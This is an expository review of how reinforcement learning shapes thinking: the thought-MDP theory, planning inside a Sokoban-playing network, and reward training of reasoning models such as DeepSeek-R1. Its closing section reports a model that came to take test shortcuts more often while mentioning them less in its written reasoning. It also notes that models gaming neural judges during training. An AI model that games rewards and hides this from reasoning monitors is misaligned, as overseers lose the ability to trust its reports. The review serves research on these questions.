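### Why a learning agent thinks anyway

Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, an idealised procedure that most model-free learning methods approximate. It calculates the value of every state under the current policy. Then, in each state, it switches to whichever action would be best if the agent took it once and followed the current policy afterwards. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Thoughts compete with ordinary actions on equal terms:

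value of acting = reward + γ × value of the next situation, with the same inner state

value of thinking = γ × value of the same situation, with the new inner state

Suppose γ is 0.9 and acting now is worth at most 0.30 to the agent. In another inner state, its policy handles the same situation much better, with a value of 0.80. Thinking its way into that state is worth 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the agent learns to think first. With more training, it may learn to act equally well from its original inner state. Acting directly is then worth 0.80, which is more than 0.72, so the agent stops thinking first.

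Their theorem generalises the first half of this example. Policy iteration replaces an action with a thought only if the thought leads to an inner state from which the present policy does better. The improvement must also make up for the delay, so with γ = 0.9 the new inner state must be worth at least 11 per cent more than acting now. Policy iteration would not adopt a thought that raised the agent's prospects from 0.30 to 0.32, because 0.9 × 0.32 is 0.288, which is less than 0.30.

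The same comparison determines when to stop thinking. Suppose one thought leads to an inner state worth 0.50, a second leads from there to one worth 0.80, and a third leads from that state to one worth 0.85. The agent should have the second thought, because 0.9 × 0.80 is 0.72, which is more than the 0.50 it can get by acting after the first. It should not have the third, because 0.9 × 0.85 is 0.765, which is less than the 0.80 it can get by acting after the second.

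Hanna and Corrado illustrate how an agent can start thinking and later stop, using a row of ten positions with a reward at the right-hand end. The agent has two inner states. Initially, its policy always moves left, away from the reward, in one state and always moves right in the other. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the left-moving state thinks, which switches it to the right-moving state, and then moves right. After four rounds, it moves right without thinking if it is near the reward, but still thinks first if it is far away. After ten rounds, it never thinks. The change spreads backwards from the reward because skipping a thought saves time only if the agent won't have to stop and think at the next position instead.

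This resembles how animals and people shift, with practice, from planning to relying on cached values. But the agent in the model doesn't plan even at the start. It picks both thoughts and moves by their cached values.

Thoughts can also help an agent find a reward. Suppose that an untrained agent reaches its target in 1 per cent of attempts from its usual inner state and in 20 per cent from a better one, and that it has the thought that leads to the better state 10 per cent of the time. It then reaches the target through the thought in at least 2 per cent of attempts (10 per cent of 20 per cent), compared with 1 per cent from its usual state. Hanna and Corrado prove that, under conditions like these, thoughts lower an upper limit on how hard the problem is to learn. The argument would not apply if the agent had the thought only 2 per cent of the time.

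### Two errands on a grid

In both the theory and the ten-position example, a useful sub-policy exists before reward training begins. To show how an agent could acquire one, Hanna and Corrado built a five-by-five grid world. An agent could move in four directions or output the letter A, B or C. The letters had no effect on the grid, but the agent's network received its whole history as input, including its earlier letters.

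The researchers first trained the network to imitate another agent, which went to the lower right corner after the letter A and to the upper left after B. That agent picked a new letter at random about a quarter of the time, often before it reached the corner. The trained network therefore wandered between the two corners, changing direction whenever it produced a different letter.

Then came a new task, which the network had never seen. It earned a reward of 1 if it reached the lower right corner and then the upper left, and nothing otherwise. Hanna and Corrado compared four agents, with five training runs for each:

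| Agent | Could it output letters? | Result of reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the two errands | Yes | Learned much faster than the others |
| Trained on the two errands | No | Began to learn, but needed many more rounds |
| Untrained | Yes | Did not learn |
| Untrained | No | Did not learn |

The untrained agents failed because they almost never completed both errands by chance, so reward had almost nothing to strengthen. Being able to output letters didn't help, since the letters weren't connected to any useful behaviour.

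The researchers were surprised that the agent with errand training could learn without letters. They found that its movements could serve as cues. After two or three steps down, for example, the network tended to keep going towards the lower right corner, much as it did after producing an A. Such sequences were harder to discover than a single letter. Thinking and acting are therefore less distinct in this agent than in the formal model, because a move can change both the world and what the agent tends to do next.

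At first, the agent that could use letters produced them on about 30 per cent of its steps. As it learned, this fell and settled at about 15 per cent, or roughly two letters in a 14-step episode. One trained agent produced an A, went to the lower right, produced a B and went to the upper left. It had dropped the useless thoughts and kept the two useful ones, but it had not learned the optimal behaviour, which is to make both trips without producing any letters.

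### A goal, or a habit of cueing itself?

Like an explicit goal, the letter A keeps the agent heading for one corner from many different positions, even though the right move changes from square to square. But the agent produces the A because training made the letter more likely after it had often come before a reward, not because the agent represents the corner or the reward as something to bring about.

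Hanna and Corrado did not run a devaluation test, but the design makes the result fairly predictable. If the errands stopped earning a reward, the agent's input at the start of the next episode would not show the change, so the agent would produce an A as before. It would stop only after further training had changed its connections. The agent has learned a habit of cueing itself, much as a person may mutter "keys" at the front door without considering why.

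The agent had already learned by imitation how to reach either corner, and the reward taught it only when to trigger each skill. In Soni and Frank's model of working memory, reward similarly trained the gates, while the contents came from elsewhere.

### The addition test

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. When a model is rewarded only for its answer, the reasoning it writes out beforehand fits the definition of a thought. The reasoning earns no reward, but it becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next token. Hanna and Corrado were inspired by DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained with rewards to reason this way.

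Their theorem implies that reward should encourage such reasoning only if it already improves a model's answers before the reward training starts. To check this, they gave 11 language models sums of five four-digit numbers, such as:

5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850 =

In the "no thinking" condition, the prompt stopped there. In the "thinking" condition, it continued with the steps of the calculation and ended with 20018 + 6850 =. Each model received 1,000 prompts of each kind. No model got more than about 7 per cent of the sums right without the extra steps, but accuracy ranged from 28.5 to 96.1 per cent with them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did best with the steps, which raised its accuracy from 5 to 96 per cent.

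The test is weak because the experimenters supplied correct partial sums, so by the end of the longer prompt a model only had to add two numbers. The test shows that a model does better once it is in a good inner state, but not that it can reach that state by itself. The theorem requires both, because an agent can select a thought only if it can produce it.

Models that wrote their own partial sums might still benefit. If a model calculated each of the three partial sums correctly 90 per cent of the time, it would get all three right about 73 per cent of the time. If it then got 96 per cent of the final additions right, its overall accuracy would be about 70 per cent, still far above 5 per cent. Hanna and Corrado did not measure this or train the models with rewards for correct sums.

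A mathematical analysis supports the idea that reward builds on what a model can already do. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) considers a model that must determine whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. The model first learns to imitate examples. Most of these examples give only the answer, but a few also show the steps. Imitation alone would need enormous amounts of data or computation to solve the task. When reward training follows, the model's responses grow longer and it learns the task. The proof covers a simplified version and requires that the share of examples with steps not shrink exponentially as the strings get longer.

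*To Think or Not to Think* (Li et al., 2025) reports a related result for models that handle both images and text. When models could either think or answer directly during training, which they settled on depended on their capability.

### When thinking stays useful

Researchers had treated thinking as a kind of action long before the thought MDP. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave an agent extra actions that changed the contents of a small memory. The agent couldn't see everything relevant, so it had to learn what to write down as well as what to do. *The act of remembering* (2020) traces this idea to the 1990s and describes forms of memory that made it work better in practice. Even an optimal agent in this position needs memory actions, because without them it would lose information about the past. In a thought MDP, the agent already sees everything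 relevant, so a thought can only change how it responds.

Thinking can also remain useful when an agent keeps meeting new situations. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained a network to find a hidden reward in small mazes and return to it as often as possible within 20 seconds. At each step the network could either move, which took 400 milliseconds of simulated time, or imagine a route of up to eight moves, which took 120 milliseconds. After 8 million episodes, it still imagined a route on about 30 per cent of its steps. The walls and reward location could be combined in 270 million ways, so the network could hardly have stored the right move for every situation.

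Jensen and colleagues also tested 94 people on the same kind of maze. People tended to think longer in situations where the trained network was more likely to imagine a route, such as when they were far from the reward.

This network comes closer to having an explicit goal than the agent on the grid does. It represents where the reward is, imagines moves, and checks whether they would lead there. If an imagined route doesn't reach the reward, the network can become less likely to take it, even before trying it. The network learned from reward when to imagine routes to its goal, and those routes then helped it choose its moves.

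In other models, thoughts provide information but carry an explicit penalty. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy popcorn at the cinema, who might remember how it tasted last time or imagine the queue. In the paper's model, each such mental action incurs a small negative reward, but even an optimal agent will think if the information is likely enough to improve its choice. When the researchers trained a network to choose between snacks, reward shaped which thoughts it had as well as how many. The network mostly examined snacks whose value was still uncertain and, when there were three, increasingly ignored the worst one. People's eye movements followed the same pattern.

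Learning when to stop thinking doesn't always improve performance. In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) trained networks that could process each situation up to eight times before acting, with a penalty for every extra round. The networks used 3.3 rounds on average across 12 tasks. They earned more reward than the best network with a fixed number of rounds on seven tasks, though only three of those differences were statistically reliable, and they earned less on four.

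### Penalties and free time

Hanna and Corrado exclude negative rewards because an agent could otherwise think just to delay a penalty. Suppose every available action leads to a penalty worth −1. With γ = 0.9, thinking for one step and then acting is worth −0.9, which is better than acting now. Thinking for ten steps is worth about −0.35, and thinking forever is worth 0. The agent would learn to keep thinking even if its thoughts never improved its actions.

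Something similar can happen in language models for a different reason. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on four mathematics problems that it had always failed to solve, so every answer earned −0.5. As its answers got longer, the loss, which training is meant to reduce, got smaller. With the usual settings, the penalty mainly affects the tokens near the end of an answer, but the loss is averaged over all the tokens. By their approximation, an answer ten times as long has about a tenth of the loss. Longer answers can therefore become more common even if the extra text doesn't help solve the problem.

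The proof that an optimal agent never thinks also depends on the discount factor γ being less than 1. Fatemi and colleagues note that developers commonly set γ to 1 when they train language models with rewards. Delay then doesn't reduce the value of a reward, so γᵏV equals V however many thoughts the agent has, and a policy that thinks can be exactly as good as one that doesn't. Useless thoughts may persist unless something else discourages them, such as a limit on length or a feature of the training method.

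### A world that does not wait

In a thought MDP, the world doesn't change while the agent thinks. This is reasonable for a board game or a written answer, but not for driving a car, as Hanna and Corrado acknowledge. They suggest letting the agent think and act at the same time in such cases. A separate discount for thoughts would account for how long they take, but not for what happens in the world meanwhile.

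*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) introduced games for testing language models under these conditions. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used two such games, Snake and Frogger, to train a small language model with rewards. In Frogger, the player has to cross a road without being hit. The traffic moved each time the model had produced a set number of tokens, even if the model hadn't decided what to do. In tests, this number ranged from 50 to 400.

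A model trained in a world that waited while it reasoned lost at least 97 per cent of its reward under the greatest time pressure. The models also attempted a round trip across the road, which none of them had practised. When the traffic moved every 50 tokens, the first model failed every time because the traffic moved while it was still reasoning. Another model, which had to act before each traffic movement, avoided that problem but often chose badly and completed only 24 per cent of its trips.

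Schneider and colleagues' own method trained the model in a moving world, showed it each change while it was reasoning, and gradually increased the speed. This model completed 69 per cent of its trips and earned more reward on average than a model that never reasoned, so thinking was still worthwhile even though the world kept changing in the meantime. But the method requires control over how fast the world changes, which designers have in a game but not on a real road.

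## A Sokoban player that learned to plan without being taught to

A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban learned, from reward for its moves, to work out routes dozens of moves ahead. Unlike Hanna and Corrado's agent, which chose when to think and whose thoughts were letters anyone could read, it has no separate actions for thinking. Its routes exist only as patterns of activity inside the network, but researchers have learned to read and rewrite them.

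### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner isn't a target, the player can no longer win.

Some mistakes are harder to see. Suppose one box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the near target earns a reward but blocks the corridor, so the player has to consider the far end before making that push.

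In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. It earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing one off, earned 10 for finishing the level and lost 0.01 at every step. A 30-step solution in which no box leaves its target is worth 4 + 10 − 0.3 = 13.7 points. The network had no model of the game for simulating moves and no search procedure.

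Its structure did suit the game, however. It keeps a set of numbers for each square of the board and updates them using the numbers for neighbouring squares. It has three layers of this kind and runs through them three times before each move. It has an actor and a critic, and in simplified form the rule for training the actor is:

change in a connection = step size × (reward that followed − reward predicted) × the connection's influence on the chosen move

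The term in brackets is one number for the whole network. The last term differs for each connection, and the computer calculates it by working backwards through the network's earlier passes. If a connection helps to represent where a box will go, and this leads to a good push, training changes the connection to make such pushes more likely.

After a billion steps of play, the network solved 99 per cent of levels it had not trained on. An agent with a built-in procedure for simulating moves solved 84 per cent. A network whose memory was similar but not laid out like the board solved 74 per cent, so the layout mattered too.

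### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues then made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board didn't change, so the network gained only extra time to compute. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another network of the same design and found that six extra steps improved its performance by 4.7 per cent. On the levels it could solve only with these extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

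This network also delayed on its own. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though every step lowered its score. Forcing it to wait for six steps eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of the circling steps with standing still. It had apparently learned from reward for results to wait until it had a better plan.

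Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour, whatever the mechanism. But a network applying complicated rules of thumb might also benefit from extra time, if the rules took several passes to work through. Researchers had to look inside the network to rule this out.

### Reading future moves

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied their own version of the network, which solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. For each square of the board, they tried to read two things from the network's activity: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each answer could be up, down, left, right or never.

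They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that add up weighted activity and pick the answer with the highest total. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square, so it could hardly have worked out a route itself.

Bush and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 1 means finding every case with no false alarms. Probes for the four directions of a box push scored 0.91 to 0.93 in the second layer and 0.81 to 0.88 in the third. A probe that received only the visible contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Probes for the agent's own steps scored 0.80 to 0.84 in the third layer.

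The plan is more like a map with arrows on it than a list of instructions. The researchers' probes predicted the agent's move two, five or ten steps ahead only a little better than probes given only the board. But the map can extend a long way. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, a probe could predict at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance.

### How the plan forms

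On levels designed to make the process easy to see, the arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. Several paths could grow at once. In one level, the plan first routed a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have cut the agent off from another box. Within the first two steps, the plan changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the paths for two boxes led to the same target until one path switched to a free target.

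These are selected examples, but Bush and colleagues also measured the process across 1,000 levels. They made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more passes. Over those passes, the plan matched the agent's later moves increasingly well.

They also built levels like the corridor example above, but varied the corridor's length. Without extra time, the network solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, which were 2 squares long. It needed three waiting steps to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors. Longer corridors should require more time if a path has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

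### Altering the plan

A probe can predict a network's behaviour from activity that has no effect on that behaviour. Similarly, a speedometer helps a passenger predict when they will arrive, but moving the needle by hand won't get them there sooner. In experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, one probe predicted fairly well which box the agent would move next, with a score of 0.74. But when the researchers altered the activity it read, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly in only 5.5 per cent of cases.

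Bush and colleagues therefore tried to rewrite the plan, using the weights that their probes had learned:

new activity at a square = old activity + the probe's weights for the desired answer

The researchers made 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along either a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then wrote "never" on the squares of the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

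| Layer altered | Agent took the long path | Same, with random weights | Box took the long route | Same, with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights' success varied a lot between sets, but the learned weights did better on average in every layer. This is much stronger evidence than the readings, because the researchers chose a change in advance and the agent carried it out. Merely disrupting the network would more likely have made the agent fail the level than solve it by a particular worse route.

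Rewriting the plan could also help. The network solved none of another 200 corridor levels without extra time. The researchers then added one arrow to its second layer, indicating that the agent would step into the mouth of the corridor. In most of these levels, the agent then pushed the obstructing box aside and won, although they had not directly changed the plan for that box.

All these levels were handmade and fairly simple. On hard levels from a standard collection, Taufeeque and colleagues got a box to move in a chosen new direction 49.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 82.5 per cent when they counted any new direction that did not obviously trap the box as a success. If they stopped interfering, the network usually went back to a better plan.

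### The parts that build the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. The network's three layers hold 96 numbers for each square, and 59 of these represent paths. For example, a high value for one of them might mean that a box on that square will move right. Erasing what these 59 had stored from the previous pass reduced the network's success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with only 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

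When a target lies to the right of a box, the network's first connections activate "right" at the box and beside the target. Other connections copy this activity to the next square, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two paths join. Walls produce negative values, which the same connections pass back along a path until the path disappears. If two paths would send a box in different directions from the same square, each inhibits the other and the stronger survives. When the researchers cut the connections between "down" and "right", both paths stayed active. They found the same main parts in four other networks they had trained separately.

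Researchers disagree somewhat about whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues say the network evaluates its plans, because it replaces those that won't work. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it does not compare the values of several complete plans and pick the best. The later work helps reconcile these views. The network drops blocked paths, but it prefers short routes mainly because they connect to a target sooner, not because it adds up the penalty for each step. So it evaluates plans, but more crudely than a chess program that scores each line of play.

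The main findings don't seem to depend on one team's judgement. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI research agents the trained network and the research question but not the answers. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the original paper's 11 findings. They did better at reading plans than at changing them, and missed the two-way search. The original paper may have been in the underlying language models' training data, but other research systems using the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

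It is less clear how far the result extends beyond Sokoban. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a more ordinary network without recurrent connections, but in a version of Pac-Man they found signs of plans for only the next 16 steps. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports that researchers could decode a foraging agent's position at different times from its internal state, but an agent can keep track of its position without planning a route.

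### Does the network have an explicit goal?

The designers chose the reward, a suitable network structure and hundreds of thousands of different levels, too many for the network to do well by memorising solutions. They didn't build in a planner or explicitly train the network to represent future moves. Under those conditions, connections that represented workable routes led to more reward, so training strengthened them.

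A planned route alone is not an explicit goal. The network does well on one of the two tests described earlier, the one in which the usual actions stop working. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed within a few steps, without further training. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of the five examples they show. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones.

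Nobody has reported a devaluation test on this network, and it could hardly pass one. Like Hanna and Corrado's agent, it would get no sign that the reward had changed, so it would keep planning routes to worthless targets until it was retrained. It even plans routes on boards with no agent to move the boxes.

Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They treat the strength of a path's activity as a kind of value and point out that it differs from the training reward because it ignores the cost of each step. This difference supports the claim that the network has its own way of choosing between routes, but it doesn't show that the network could stop pushing boxes onto targets if it learned that doing so was no longer worthwhile. For now, the best description is that the network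 works out its routes afresh, while the worth of a target is fixed in its connections, much like a cached value.

A fairer test would need a network that receives its rewards as an input and remembers them from one level to the next. Researchers could train it with red and blue targets, then freeze its connections and put it in a room without boxes, where stepping on a red target brings a large penalty. If the network has an explicit goal and has learned that the penalty also applies in Sokoban, it should avoid pushing boxes onto red targets from the first level after it returns. Researchers could then use the probes to check whether it still forms plans that lead to red targets but drops those plans, or no longer forms them.

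## Language models rewarded only for correct answers

Researchers had to decode the Sokoban network's plans from its activity, but anyone can read the thoughts of a reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), an influential account of how to train one. The paper describes a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned from reward alone, without first imitating worked solutions.

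### One score for a whole answer

DeepSeek began with a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and used a short template to instruct it to reason first and then answer. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program scored them on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the right markers. Nothing graded the reasoning itself. The company decided against using another neural network as a judge, because in long training runs models tend to find ways to score well without solving the problem.

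The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model writes four answers, all in the right format, and only the first is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25. The standard deviation, calculated as in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026), is √0.1875, or about 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

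The group's average takes the place of a critic, since it indicates how well the model is likely to do on this question. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A correct answer has a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. Its advantage is 3.87 if it is the only correct answer out of 16, but only 0.26 if 15 of the 16 are correct. The method also keeps changes to the model small by capping how far an update can push a token's probability and by using a KL penalty to discourage the model from drifting far from an earlier version of itself.

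### Why useless steps gain too

An answer may run to thousands of tokens, but it gets a single advantage value. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that every token in an answer, including filler, therefore gets the same credit. In the correct answer above, a check that caught a mistake would get 1.73, and so would a remark that the problem is interesting. If a wrong answer contains nine sound steps and one error, all ten steps get −0.58.

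Even when every token gets equal credit, reward mostly changes what the model does at points where it had several likely options. In the standard calculation, the push towards a token is the advantage multiplied by the probability that the model would have chosen a different one. With an advantage of 1.73, a token that was 99 per cent certain gets a push of 1.73 × 0.01, or about 0.02, while one that was 50 per cent certain gets about 0.87.

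Many answers are needed to separate the effect of the check from that of the remark. Suppose that checking raises the chance of success from 20 to 40 per cent, that the remark makes no difference, and that each appears in half of the answers, independently of the other. In a sample of 16 answers, the difference in success between those with and without the remark varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. That is more than the 20 points that checking adds, so the remark can easily look like the better habit. With 1,600 answers, the standard deviation falls to about 2.3 points, and the benefit of checking is clear. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers (10,400 updates with 512 answers each). But if the remark always accompanied the check, no number of answers would separate their effects, just as Thorndike's child could not have learned to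 connect "triangle" with the shape alone if every triangle had been red.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) points out that a method that appears more often receives more total credit. If four of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1. If three of them use algebra and one uses a diagram, algebra receives 3 and the diagram receives 1, even though both methods work.

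One remedy is to give each step its own credit. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, cut each answer in five places and had the model write four continuations from each cut. They used the share of continuations that ended correctly to estimate the value of the answer up to that cut, and credited a step if it raised this estimate. After the same number of updates, a small model trained this way was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

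However, the continuations made up 91 per cent of the text the model generated. For the same amount of text, ordinary GRPO could make 584 updates instead of 50, and it finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead. Singh and colleagues used small models and short training runs, but their result helps explain how such a crude signal can work. Crude credit takes little computation, and a large number of answers can make up for much of its imprecision.

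### Which habits grew

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers became longer, and it more often reconsidered a step or tried another approach. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more common. In one answer, the model broke off a calculation with "Wait, wait. Wait." and started again from the beginning.

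Some of the extra length may have had other causes. The company doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 updates, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. Fatemi and colleagues found that training can also lengthen answers that never succeed.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed counts for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. After GRPO training, its use of "Wait" rose from 0.3 to about 5.7 times per answer, and its answers grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,500. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The answers also became more alike, with the average number of different openings across sixteen attempts at the same problem falling from 15.6 to 3.2.

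Not every model picks up such habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models of similar size the same reward training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 per cent accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30 per cent.

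Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to look for four habits in the answers: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reward training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained Llama to imitate examples that contained the habits, then repeated the reward training. Llama now did as well as Qwen, even when every example reached a wrong answer, so the improvement did not come from learning correct solutions. With examples of meaningless filler of the same length, Llama's accuracy stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent, so extra length alone was not enough.

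This is strong evidence, at least for Countdown, that reward needs useful habits to work on, as Hanna and Corrado's theorem implies. Reward also strengthened only some habits. When Llama started with all four, checking and backtracking increased, while setting subgoals and working backwards declined. Working backwards is the habit closest to planning from an explicit goal, but trying combinations and checking them apparently earned more reward.

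A model can still use the target number in a question as an explicit goal, since changing the number immediately calls for different steps. The reward has no such role in the model's text, because it arrives only after an answer is complete and is absent when people later use the model. The model's habits come from learning from past reward, not from a signal that grades each thought as the model writes it. Whether such models nevertheless come to seek reward is a separate dispute.

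### New ways of thinking, or better use of old ones?

DeepSeek presented checking and reflection as strategies its model had developed through reward. Other researchers argued that base models could already reason this way and that reward only made them do it more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

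The number of attempts allowed can change which of two models solves more problems. If a base model solves each of 100 problems 1 per cent of the time, it will solve one on average with a single attempt at each, but about 92 with 256 attempts at each. A trained model that always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the rest scores 60 either way. Training has made the model far more useful, but it can no longer solve 40 problems that the base model occasionally solved.

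Yue and colleagues found this pattern, in a milder form, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but their base models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

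Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score over many attempts, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems from a set of school mathematics questions, at least one solution used sound reasoning. Given many attempts, the base models also did better than the reward-trained models on programming problems, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that imitation can add abilities the base model lacks.

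Yue and colleagues conclude that reward did not create fundamentally new reasoning in these models, but they leave open whether much more training would. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reward training can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if the problems follow a suitable curriculum. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that reward can create new abilities, by improving small steps that a model already gets right sometimes until it can link them into chains it could not produce before.

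If a solution needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it succeeds about 36 per cent of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it would almost certainly not produce the whole solution in 256 attempts. Whether the trained model's ability counts as new therefore depends partly on whether one is counting steps or whole solutions.

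Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, sorted the sentences that reasoning models write into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that made it produce that kind of step. They then built hybrids in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model's activity determined when to induce each kind of step.

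For four models trained with reward alone, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model, although the researchers steered only 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. For four models that had learned by imitation, the hybrids closed only 11 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reward mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has. The test is imperfect because they trained the directions to predict the reasoning model's words, so the directions may carry some of what that model had learned. However, 15 directions could hardly contain the solutions to hundreds of problems.

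Zhang and colleagues tried an even simpler combination. They used the base model to generate the answer, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This happened at about 4 per cent of token positions.

| How Zhang and colleagues produced the answers | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
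| Same opening, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two models differed | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two models differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The trained model's choices recovered about 90 per cent of its gain. A single opening word, "Alright", recovered about a third, perhaps because it tends to introduce a careful, wordy solution. Fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later choices, so that benefit depends on where the model reconsiders and what it does next.

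Although these tokens make up only 4 per cent of the text, each one changes everything the base model writes afterwards, and getting a few choices right can be most of what it takes to solve a problem. The experiment therefore shows where the improvement occurs, but it doesn't prove that the trained model learned little. With 256 attempts at each problem, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4 per cent. A model can evidently gain most of the trained model's accuracy without losing as much variety.

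The evidence suggests that reward mostly changes which thoughts the models in these experiments select. This change can still produce long solutions that the base model would almost never have found.

### When training acts on the written thoughts

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a language model only for correct answers does not by itself ensure that its written reasoning causes the answer, or that a reader could work out the answer from that reasoning. Developers might therefore want to grade the reasoning too, especially if it mentions something undesirable, such as passing a test by a shortcut instead of solving the problem.

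Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates how training affects a model's written reasoning, using a small existing run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

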